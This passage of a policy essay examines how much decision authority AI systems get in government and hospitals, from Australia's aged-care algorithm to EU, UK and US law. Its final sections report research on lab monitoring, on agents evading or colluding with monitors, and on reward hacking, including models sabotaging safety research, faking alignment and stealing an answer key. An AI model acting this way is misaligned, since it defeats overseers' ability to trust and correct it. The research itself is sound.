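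In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. Its sponsors were the opposition's Anne Ruston, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens and the independent David Pocock. The bill would have let a qualified assessor overturn a result if she believed the tool had understated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The governing Labor party voted against it and had the numbers to block it in the House of Representatives, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. Aged Care Insite later reported that the House had rejected it.

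The government offered smaller changes. Rae promised human oversight of contested decisions, according to Egan's (2026) *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The department also let assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes this as avoiding the simplest solution, which is to let assessors overrule the tool.

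The boundary could become harder to monitor if assessors edit the inputs to get the decision they want. Suppose a man scores 57 points and the next level of funding starts at 60. His assessor is sure he needs the higher level. She can't award it, but she can reopen the form and change "sometimes needs help with bathing" to "always". He gets his care, but the records now show that she and the algorithm agreed, so anyone who later uses them to check the threshold will find no evidence of a problem. If she had been able to override the algorithm, she would have left the true answer in the form and recorded her disagreement with the result.

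The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his finding that the department had failed to understand important parts of the legal framework it had itself created, and might still not understand them. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, official statements had seemed to connect the current tool with earlier trials and consultations, but these had concerned older versions and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, was told to wait ten to eleven months.

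Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, and called for an independent evaluation to do that. He made ten recommendations, including a change in the law so that assessors can override the algorithm. The case is therefore strong evidence about how authority moved, but we can learn little from it about how often the algorithm is wrong. The algorithm could still turn out to be accurate, but the department had made it impossible to tell.

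By late November assessors still had no override. The government had published some of the calculation rules on 6 October and announced a stronger review route for some decisions on 16 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that a route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and ministers promised an independent review in the first half of that year. According to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation.

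### Computers and "evaluative determinations"

While that argument went on, the same government proposed to automate decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It introduced a bill to do so on 14 May 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026).

The bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the explanatory memorandum defines these as cases in which someone exercises a discretion, makes an evaluative judgment or forms a state of mind. This definition comes close to listing the decisions whose outcomes can't be verified.

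The government defends automating decisions by pointing to cost and volume. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that the scheme's costs are growing very fast and that the provisions include protections and requirements for how decisions are automated. Ministers have spoken of "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria. A claim for an $80 taxi ride fits that description. Software can check, and an auditor can recheck the next day, that the plan covers transport, the ride took place, the price is within the limit and enough money is left.

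The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) accepts this part of the case and compares such automation to using a calculator. But it objects that the bill's text goes much further and could let a computer decide a person's support needs and access to funding, where there is no single right answer. The university's Human Technology Institute (2026) also objected to ministers automating decisions by legislative instrument and to what it called hidden limitations on review. Ed Santow, the institute's co-director and a former human rights commissioner, said an automated decision would be harder to review than a human one. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) proposed prohibiting automated decisions altogether.

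The rest of the bill shows what a computer might have to evaluate. Before the scheme funds a support, officials must consider whether it is value for money, what a family can reasonably provide, and whether refusing it could harm family relationships. Suppose a mother has cared for her disabled son every night for six years and asks for two nights of paid help a week. Software could estimate the cost of the help, and perhaps the chance that she will become ill without it, but someone still has to decide how much exhaustion a parent should bear before the public pays.

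The critics have the better argument about the text, because the government's own examples do not require the power it asked for. A clause limited to claims that meet listed, factual criteria would have covered the taxi ride, and officials would have had to return to parliament to automate more. Under the broad clause, the range of automated decisions could grow step by step through legislative instruments, which parliament can examine but which attract much less attention than a bill.

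The House agreed to amendments on 1 July, and more followed in the Senate on 18 August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) covers the August changes at length, from kickbacks to debt recovery, but does not mention automation. It records no final vote, and it confirms that from January 2028 the bill would base access to the scheme on a standardised assessment of what a person can do. Together, a standardised score and a power to automate evaluative judgments would give the NDIS the two features that caused trouble in aged care.

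### A quota for agentic government

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services on agentic AI within two years. The plan, as quoted in an opinion article by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, calls for the AI to be an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time" without human intervention. Ministries will be judged partly on how quickly they adopt AI and how well they master it.

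A boundary based on verifiability is set by checking which decisions qualify, whereas a quota fixes the number in advance. Suppose a government has 400 services and 120 meet the five conditions. A quota of half requires 200, so ministries must automate 80 services that do not qualify. They will also feel pressure to choose the ones that are easiest to automate, which may not be those where mistakes do the least harm.

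Ministries could also meet the target without changing much. A ministry that splits "renew a driving licence" into four services by type of vehicle gains three towards its target. Scoring by speed also penalises testing. A ministry that runs a system in shadow mode for six months, or alternates it with staff to get a fair comparison, will look slower than one that switches it on immediately. And if the AI "improves in real time", the system in use this month may not be the one somebody tested last month.

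The quota would do little harm if more than half of the services already qualified, and many government services, such as renewing a licence or booking an appointment, involve little judgment. A deadline can also move a useful system out of a pilot that might otherwise last for years, and a ministry that has to automate something might pay for the measurement that makes a service eligible. Whether this happens depends on what the government counts. A target for services that pass a published test, with an error rate that outsiders can check, would reward ministries for measuring their services.

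Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They cite Arkansas and Idaho, which replaced nurses with algorithms to assess home care. Some people with cerebral palsy or quadriplegia lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care before courts stopped the systems. Automating home care had therefore already gone wrong in this way elsewhere when Australia did it in 2025. But the American systems were older and simpler, and each ran in a single agency, so they don't show what agentic AI would do across a government.

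### How central banks gained new tasks

Human institutions with technical mandates have also taken on more tasks, in Britain mostly through open political decisions. The government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997 and soon moved banking supervision to another body. After the financial crisis, parliament handed supervision back and created a committee at the Bank to watch for risks to the whole financial system. In March 2021 the chancellor added the transition to a net zero economy to the remit of the committee that sets interest rates. Success on that task is especially hard to measure. A minister or parliament made each change in public, so voters knew whom to hold responsible for any tasks they may have thought unwise.

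The euro area is a harder case. The treaty governing the European Central Bank makes price stability the bank's main goal. In March 2015 the bank began buying €60 billion of bonds and other assets a month, mostly government debt. By the end of 2018 it held more than €2 trillion of public bonds under the programme, with no change to the treaty. In critics' view, a bank trusted to set interest rates was now influencing how cheaply governments could borrow, and with it the fortunes of savers and homeowners.

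The bank's defenders reply that its goal never changed. Prices in the euro area were falling at the start of 2015 and interest rates were already close to zero, so the bank needed another way to raise inflation to its target. Its statute allows it to buy and sell securities. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2018, although Germany's constitutional court objected in 2020 that the bank had not shown it had weighed the side effects.

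Both sides have a point, because a mandate that fixes only the goal leaves open how much the means may change. A hospital program told to reduce idle minutes could switch from rearranging operations to choosing patients whose operations are short, and its measure would stay the same. The sample mandate prevents this by listing the permitted actions as well as the goal. A central banker might answer that such a list would have left the bank helpless in 2015. The hospital would have less trouble with a list, because its program can stop and ask a manager in the building, whereas every EU government must agree to change the treaty.

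## Who enforces the boundary

A list of permitted actions restrains a scheduling program only if someone notices forbidden actions and can stop them. Suppose the hospital's program starts cancelling operations without asking. The duty manager can see the cancellations that evening and switch the program off. But if the cancellations have cut overtime and the hospital is short of money, the board may prefer to amend the mandate to allow them. A health ombudsman would not have that financial incentive, but might not hear of the problem for a year.

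The table compares possible enforcers by whether they can see, understand and stop a breach, and whether they benefit when an AI makes more decisions. The answers are judgments about typical cases.

| Enforcer | Sees a breach? | Understands it? | Can stop it? | Gains from a wider domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating agency | Yes, if staff read the logs | Usually, though the supplier may know more | Immediately | Yes, through lower costs |
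| Legislature | Rarely, without a report or a scandal | The purpose, but seldom the software | Yes, but slowly | Sometimes: cheaper services, and someone else to blame |
| Courts | Only when somebody sues | The law, and the software with expert help | Yes, often years later | No |
| Auditors and ombudsmen | Yes, with a right to see records | Often, if they employ specialists | Usually not: they recommend | Little, unless the agency pays them |
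| Product regulators | Faults in a product more easily than new uses of it | Yes, within their field | Yes, by ordering a withdrawal | Little |
| Affected people | Only in their own case, if they know an AI decided it | Their own circumstances, but not the system | No: they can complain or sue | Some do, through faster decisions |
| AI monitors | Any action that reaches the log | Familiar breaches better than new ones | Immediately, if they can block actions | Depends on who runs them |

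The agency that operates the AI is best placed to enforce the boundary, but it also has the most to gain from doing nothing. A hospital can address this conflict of interest by leaving the off switch with the duty manager and having separate software copy every log entry to an outside auditor. The hospital's board could still tolerate a breach, but it couldn't hide the breach from the auditor.

Legislatures are most useful before a system is deployed. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) warns departments that Senate committees will ask whether a bill lets a system make discretionary or evaluative decisions. Its examples of such decisions include whether a person has made reasonable efforts and whether an action is in the public interest. The committees can criticise such a bill, but a government with enough votes can still pass it.

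### Inspections and complaints

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and go to court, and they step in when someone reports a problem.

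McCubbins and Schwartz responded to the charge that the US Congress neglected oversight. They argued that members sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, because patrols spend time on decisions that bother nobody, while alarms direct attention to those that do and leave much of the monitoring to other people.

Alarms work poorly for people who don't know that software decided their case, or who are too ill to appeal. They also miss harms too small for anyone to report, such as eight extra seconds at a crossing.

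Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 500 benefit claims in a city and 500 in the surrounding countryside. An advice centre helps people in the city, and 30 per cent of those wrongly refused there appeal, compared with 4 per cent in the countryside. Officials receive 150 justified appeals from the city and 20 from the countryside, and send their inspectors to the city. If they had re-examined a random 5 per cent of refusals, they would have expected to find about 25 wrongful ones in each place.

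AI is changing how much work both methods take. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaint bodies. Some of the extra complaints may come from people who would once have stayed silent, but a tribunal that receives 600 appeals a month and can decide only 200 will soon be too far behind to help anyone. Caputo suggests that legislators' staff could use AI to query an agency's records directly, which would reduce the work of patrols. He concedes that this won't help if legislators don't want to look.

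### Automated and signed decisions in the UK

Until February 2026, UK data protection law prohibited significant decisions by software alone, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new system as more permissive and reliant on safeguards. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, people have four rights: to be told about the decision, to put their side of the case, to have a human step in, and to challenge the result.

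According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, these rights apply only if a system makes a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Suppose a council that uses AI refuses a woman's housing application. If no official took part, she has all four rights. If an officer properly considered the AI's recommendation before signing the refusal, Article 22C gives her none of them, though housing law may let her ask for a review. If the officer signed without reading the recommendation, the safeguards should still apply, but she would have to find out how the officer worked. An agency can therefore benefit legally from adding a reviewer, and has little reason to check how carefully the reviewer reads.

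A different rule applies when an official signs the decision. The authority must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer the legal question. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) traces this rule to a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils. Teachers were threatening not to help with selection, so the education secretary ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan to replace the schools. The judge Lord Diplock concluded that the education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

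| | Article 22C safeguards | Duty to inquire |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Software, without meaningful human involvement | An official, with or without AI |
| Who must comply | Public bodies and companies | Public bodies |
| What it requires | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Reasonable steps to obtain the necessary information |
| When it helps | Mostly after a decision, one case at a time | Before a decision |
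| Main weakness | Thin human review can hide an automated decision | Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient |

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI should also ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. For example, if an officer refuses an application because software rates a document as a probable forgery, she should know how often that rating is wrong. Huq thinks the existing test can accommodate this question. He discusses the legal scholar Paul Craig, who doubts that the test is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights.

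Agencies do not always have the information that Huq's argument would require. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) finds no adequate assessment of how two AI tools affected the quality of asylum decisions or how far the tools discriminated. Courts are also unsure how to review such systems. *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) lists unsettled questions, including how far judges must defer to a model's predictions and whether source code and training data can count as reasons. In a lecture, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, examined where judicial review is not yet adequate for these systems.

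The data regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) explains. But neither legal tool requires the outcome to be verifiable. UK law keeps strict limits for sensitive data such as health records, but otherwise allows an agency to automate a decision that nobody can verify, as long as it provides the safeguards.

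### Scores and changed uses in the EU

The EU still prohibits solely automated decisions by default, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In December 2023 its Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA disclosed only the outline of its method and said that the lender had made the decision.

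The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the law would leave a gap in the woman's protection, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

This test depends on how people use the score. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below a cutoff, while the other reviews those applicants' income and refuses 55 of every 100. The score probably counts as a decision at the first bank but may not at the second. An enforcer therefore needs data on how often people override the score, which the company that produces it may not have.

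According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gives people a right to a genuine explanation of such a score, and a complex description of the algorithm does not satisfy that right.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products, based on their *intended purpose*, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For many systems, this purpose determines whether the Act treats them as high-risk. Organisations must use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They become the provider and take on the provider's duties if they substantially modify a high-risk system or give another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

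This rule would probably cover the finance office's rating of surgeons by their forecast operating times. Software that books operating theatres need not be high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating workers' performance. Once the postponed duties apply, the hospital would have to manage the risks of the rating, document it and assess whether it complied with the Act.

The rule has gaps. If a duty manager stops reading the requests she approves, the program decides more, but its intended purpose stays the same. A system that keeps learning can also change without a new assessment if the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. Regulators also have to find out about a change in use, which may be as small as a finance office opening a spreadsheet.

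### Principles and reasons in the United States

US courts can review both a grant of authority and how an agency uses it. Since 1928, Congress has had to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this requirement is easy to meet. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for failing it since 1935, and has accepted instructions as broad as regulating in the public interest. In *Consumers' Research* (2025), as Caputo notes, the Court declined to revive a stricter doctrine. A law could therefore meet the requirement while letting an agency pursue goals whose achievement nobody could measure.

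Courts scrutinize an agency's reasons more closely. They judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. Under "hard look" review, the agency must have examined the relevant data, considered the important aspects of the problem and connected the facts to its choice.

In the leading case, from 1983, regulators had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers were mostly choosing belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found that the regulators had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The judges did not need to calculate how many lives airbags would save to reach that finding.

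Using an AI makes this kind of review less reliable because the stated reasons may not be the real ones, as with rules drafted by Gemini. Caputo warns that judges who demand ordinary explanations for AI outputs may learn only that the agency can give a convincing explanation, though he accepts that human officials also invent reasons after deciding. Courts may gain power in one respect, because an order to correct an algorithm affects every later case, while overturning one official's decision may not change her later ones.

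### A dossier for each system

Caputo's remedy in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* is a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the official record that courts review. The dossier's main elements might look like this for a benefits agency.

| Element | What the agency would record |
|---|---|
| Scope and decision role | Whether the AI advises or decides, and whether reviewers actually use their discretion |
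| Data | Where the training data came from, and what is missing |
| Performance | Error rates, overall and for different groups |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, and the response to each weakness |
| Monitoring | How staff will detect a decline, and what triggers a review |
| Explanations | What staff can reconstruct about one decision, and the limits of that account |
| Change log | Each retraining or new data source, with the reason |
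| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who may change it |
| Supplier's terms | Audit rights, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

The agency would also have to give notice of a "material model change", an update that significantly alters outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. Suppose staff run 10,000 old claims through a new version. Both versions approve 6,000, but the new one refuses 500 that the old one approved and approves 500 that the old one refused. The approval rate is the same, but 1,000 people would receive a different answer. If an update in effect changes the rule the agency applies, Caputo would require the agency to follow the procedure for amending a rule.

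Judges would then practise what Caputo calls "deference to audit". If an agency has kept its dossier, tested the system and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Claimants could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed. Caputo would combine auditors inside each agency with outside ones, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. The systems with the greatest impact would also be reviewed centrally.

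When an agency loses, the court would not have to cancel every decision the AI had made. It could order a specific fix, or return the matter to the agency and leave the decisions in place. If the AI had systematically refused people who qualified, the court might have to cancel all of the decisions.

The dossier would help most with detecting and understanding a breach. Its entry on decision role could expose reviewers who approve everything. But an agency could complete every entry for a decision that has no checkable answer, perhaps by reporting how often the AI agrees with past officials. The dossier would fit the proposal better if it also stated who scores the outcome, by what criterion and how soon.

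### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia has not yet decided who would enforce its rules. iTnews reported that on 20 July 2026 the government asked the attorney-general to lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The industry minister promised transparency and a code of practice for the whole public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. But iXBT's *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) reported that the government had not decided which body would check compliance, which systems the framework would cover, whether contractors would have to comply, what explanations people would receive or how they could appeal.

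A public consultation on the work had already run from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. The department received more than 40 submissions and said it would use them to act on a recommendation from the Robodebt Royal Commission. The government's privacy reforms moved faster. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), from the Attorney-General's portfolio, announced draft legislation on 31 August.

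A week later the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that the government had still made no commitment to safeguards. That seems too harsh after the July announcement, although the announcement was not binding. According to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, create a public register of systems, let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them and require a human override for high-risk uses. Kate Chaney's *ADM Bill 2026* (2026) adds a fast right to review. Her plan comes closest of the Australian plans to a boundary based on the kind of decision, and it names an enforcer. As an independent, she needs other parties' votes to pass it.

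A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. Federal agencies and many companies must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions software makes, or substantially helps to make, with personal information, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026). Because the duty also covers software that only assists, an agency cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision. But a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, not individual ones, so someone who reads it may still not know whether software helped to refuse their claim.

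### What AI companies reserve for people

AI developers face the same choice when they let AI agents do research on new models. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that companies disclose how much authority these agents have. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies would report:

- which major decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or putting a new model to work inside the company
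- how often the people who approve those decisions reject flawed proposals that testers have planted
- every instance in which an AI made a reserved decision anyway

People still make the major decisions, according to the public evidence that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed in November 2026. However, Anthropic had said only that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", without naming them. Human approval may also be a weak check. In one trial they cite, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting in 86 per cent of cases.

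Planting flaws to test reviewers has a precedent in US airport security, where authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

The companies' answers would be hard to compare. A company that reserves three decisions and reports no breaches may be less careful than one that reserves twelve and reports two. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a US government centre write the standard, possibly with a common list of decisions, and that outsiders check the reports. They doubt that voluntary checks will be enough. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most extensive so far, but readers could not see most of the decisive evidence, and it went ahead without a planned check of how much computing power the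 company devoted to safety.

AI systems already do most of the monitoring at these companies. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags, reviewers working at that rate would need 100 weeks to read them all, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

Monitors also detect breaches faster than people stop them. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run. Monitors that block individual actions respond faster, though an agent can keep looking for a way around them.

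A second monitor helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of breaches will together miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but may still miss nearly 10 per cent if they come from the same model and have the same blind spots. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that monitors could share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them.

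### Whether human oversight legitimizes flawed systems

In 2022, Ben Green questioned the whole approach after examining 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions by software alone, some protected an official's discretion to depart from the software, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, and the experiments on automation bias support him. In his view, the policies therefore give agencies an excuse to use flawed systems, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame instead of the people who bought the system.

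Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and approve or reject it through a democratic process.

Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that a reviewer who sees only the final output cannot correct a bad objective, because harmful results often come from a system working exactly as its designers intended. He wants public bodies to set limits on a system's objective, data, independent action and retraining before launch, and to award contracts only to suppliers that show how their systems implement those limits.

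One reply distinguishes routine review from a right to contest a decision, and Green's evidence is much stronger against routine review. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day has little information that the software lacks, but a person who hears an appeal under Article 22C may learn that the software misidentified the claimant as her sister. The Australian aged-care case also shows what people can lose when an agency removes an override that its assessors wanted to use.

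*Reason giving without reasoners* (Australian Public Law, 2025) discusses the work of the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can be a sensible way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions without using too many resources. This is plausible for a thoroughly tested system, but in that case the testing protects people and the official's signature adds little, which is close to Green's position.

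Green's remedy has drawbacks too. An agency with 200 small systems cannot hold a serious public debate about each one, and if it tried, people would soon stop attending. The agency could reserve full review for systems that would do serious harm if they failed, but someone would have to decide which systems those are.

### Who certifies that an outcome is verifiable

If AI may decide only matters with verifiable outcomes, whoever certifies outcomes as verifiable sets the limits of its authority. An agency that certifies its own decisions will be tempted to expand what its AI may decide. An independent body could certify them instead, but someone would still have to decide who appoints that body and checks its work.

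Existing rules often let an interested party draw the boundary. Under the AI Act, a provider writes its own system's intended purpose. In the UK, a minister can specify by regulation which automated decisions count as significant and can vary the required safeguards, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The minister has an interest in these rules because government departments make automated decisions themselves.

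Evidence can settle part of a certification. Two outside teams could separately score the same 200 past decisions as good or bad. If they agree on 196, people can evidently apply the criterion. If they agree on 110, they are doing little better than chance, which would produce about 100 agreements. But how much agreement is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be, as with the threshold for restricting a product. By the proposal's own test, then, an AI should not make the final decision on how much is enough.

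The chain of checkers can end if they check one another. A legislature could write the test, and a body that neither runs nor sells the systems could apply it and publish its evidence. Anyone affected could challenge a certificate in court, and voters could remove the legislators. A hospital that wanted AI to decide more matters would then have to persuade several groups that would not share in the savings.

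This arrangement fails if one party controls most of it. A government that wants cheaper services may appoint the certifier, run the system and hold a majority in parliament, while the courts ask only whether its decision was irrational. Parliament could reduce the risk by having its own auditor, rather than a minister, appoint the certifier.

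## Widening, narrowing or withdrawing the authority

Suppose a program that schedules operating theatres has worked within its mandate for a year. Overtime is down, fewer operations are cancelled on the day, and the hospital's managers now want the program to decide which patients to treat first. Their main argument is its record. The strength of that argument depends on how much the new decisions differ from the old ones.

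### What a good record predicts

A program's record is the best evidence about further cases of the same kind. Suppose the program has made 3,000 changes without exceeding its authority. If it breached its authority in one change in 1,000 on average, the chance of seeing no breaches in 3,000 changes would be only about 5 per cent, so the rate is probably lower.

This reasoning assumes that next year will resemble last year. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents, treats performance as a property of the whole configuration of model, surrounding software, setting, and the person or institution that grants authority. If the supplier installs a new model, the hospital's 3,000 results come from a program it no longer runs.

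Zhu and Cai also warn that a high success rate can hide frequent failure. If a system succeeds with probability p each time and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. A scheduler that does well on 99 days out of 100 has an 8 per cent chance of getting through 250 working days without a bad day.

The theatre-scheduling record is weaker evidence for a similar task with measurable results, such as booking the hospital's endoscopy rooms. Managers could count each theatre schedule as a fraction of an endoscopy schedule. If 950 of 1,000 theatre schedules met the hospital's target and each counts as a fiftieth, the record is equivalent to 19 successes in 20 endoscopy schedules. If a trial in endoscopy then produces 21 successes in 30, the estimated success rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. With the theatre schedules counted at full value, the estimate would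 be 94 per cent, and the disappointing trial would hardly have affected it.

Nobody knows the right fraction beforehand, and an AI can be good at one skill and poor at a closely related one. Zhu and Cai cite a 2025 study of AI agents in microscopy, in which agents that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do competent laboratory work. But a wrong guess about endoscopy does limited harm, because a few hundred endoscopy schedules will correct it.

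If managers give the AI's past record too much weight when they extend its authority to a question of value, such as which patient to treat first, no later result will show them their mistake.

There is still a case for some transfer. A model that can forecast the length of an operation from clinical notes may also be able to forecast which patients will get worse while they wait, and much of prioritising patients consists of such forecasts. A program that has always asked for approval when its mandate required it has also shown behaviour that would be useful under any mandate.

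Neither argument applies to a conventional optimisation program, which cannot read notes and obeys its limits because a programmer coded them. For a system built on a language model, the evidence of good conduct may be weaker than it looks, because obeying a limit counts as evidence only when breaking it would have improved the score. If that was true of just 12 of the 3,000 changes, a system that broke its limits in one in five such cases would still have about a 7 per cent chance of a clean record. The hospital can count these cases in the log, and testers can create more of them.

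### Training on tasks with a checker

AI developers face a similar question in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. They want to know whether training on tasks with an automatic checker also improves performance on tasks without one.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training tasks and the source of the reward separately. The tasks ranged from mathematics to open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks an answer against a known solution, or from a reward model, a second AI that scores the answer's quality. Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. Training on mathematics with a verifier improved chat much less. On open-ended tasks, the gains from a verifier levelled off whichever training prompts were used, and larger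 gains required both a reward model and open-ended prompts.

Training these models on checkable tasks helped only a limited amount with open-ended ones. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave single answers without extended reasoning, so larger systems may behave differently. The open-ended gains show only that a judge preferred the new answers.

### Cheating that spreads

The hospital also needs to know whether bad conduct on scored tasks carries over to other tasks. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn its reward by cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks with loopholes that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. They taught the models about the loopholes through a prompt or through synthetic documents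 added to the training data.

Models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share their developers' aims and sabotaged safety research. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes the effect more cautiously, as appearing "in some evaluations". When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but did not misbehave more widely.

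The study fits earlier findings. According to the review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating went on to cheat in new settings and sometimes misbehaved in other ways.

Later attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to cheat when a prompt described the loopholes, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs where models had learned about the loopholes from documents and then cheated, average misbehaviour across six tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent.

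Much of that came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant can invent a legal violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. One model did this in 65 per cent of trials. The same model, retrained from a different random starting point, did so in 39 per cent, and one run of a larger model did so in 15 per cent.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and left loopholes in the environment. Misbehaviour rose only in the training runs where the model learned to cheat. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable kept its scores close to those of models that never cheated, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from doing this.

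Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than it did without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's answers about cheating were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour after further training. A hospital that receives an updated model should test it again, even if it answers questions about rules sensibly.

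Some other experiments with open models have produced frequent cheating but almost no wider misbehaviour, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the training. A follow-up at Anthropic suggests it may also depend on whether the model can see a score. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before the training. In tests without a clear grader, it appeared well behaved.

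This finding is a problem for the hospital's managers, because to let a system rank patients they would have to give it a score to rank them by, and they could not infer from its good behaviour without a score how it would behave with one. Ordinary testing may not reveal this either. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment of that severity.

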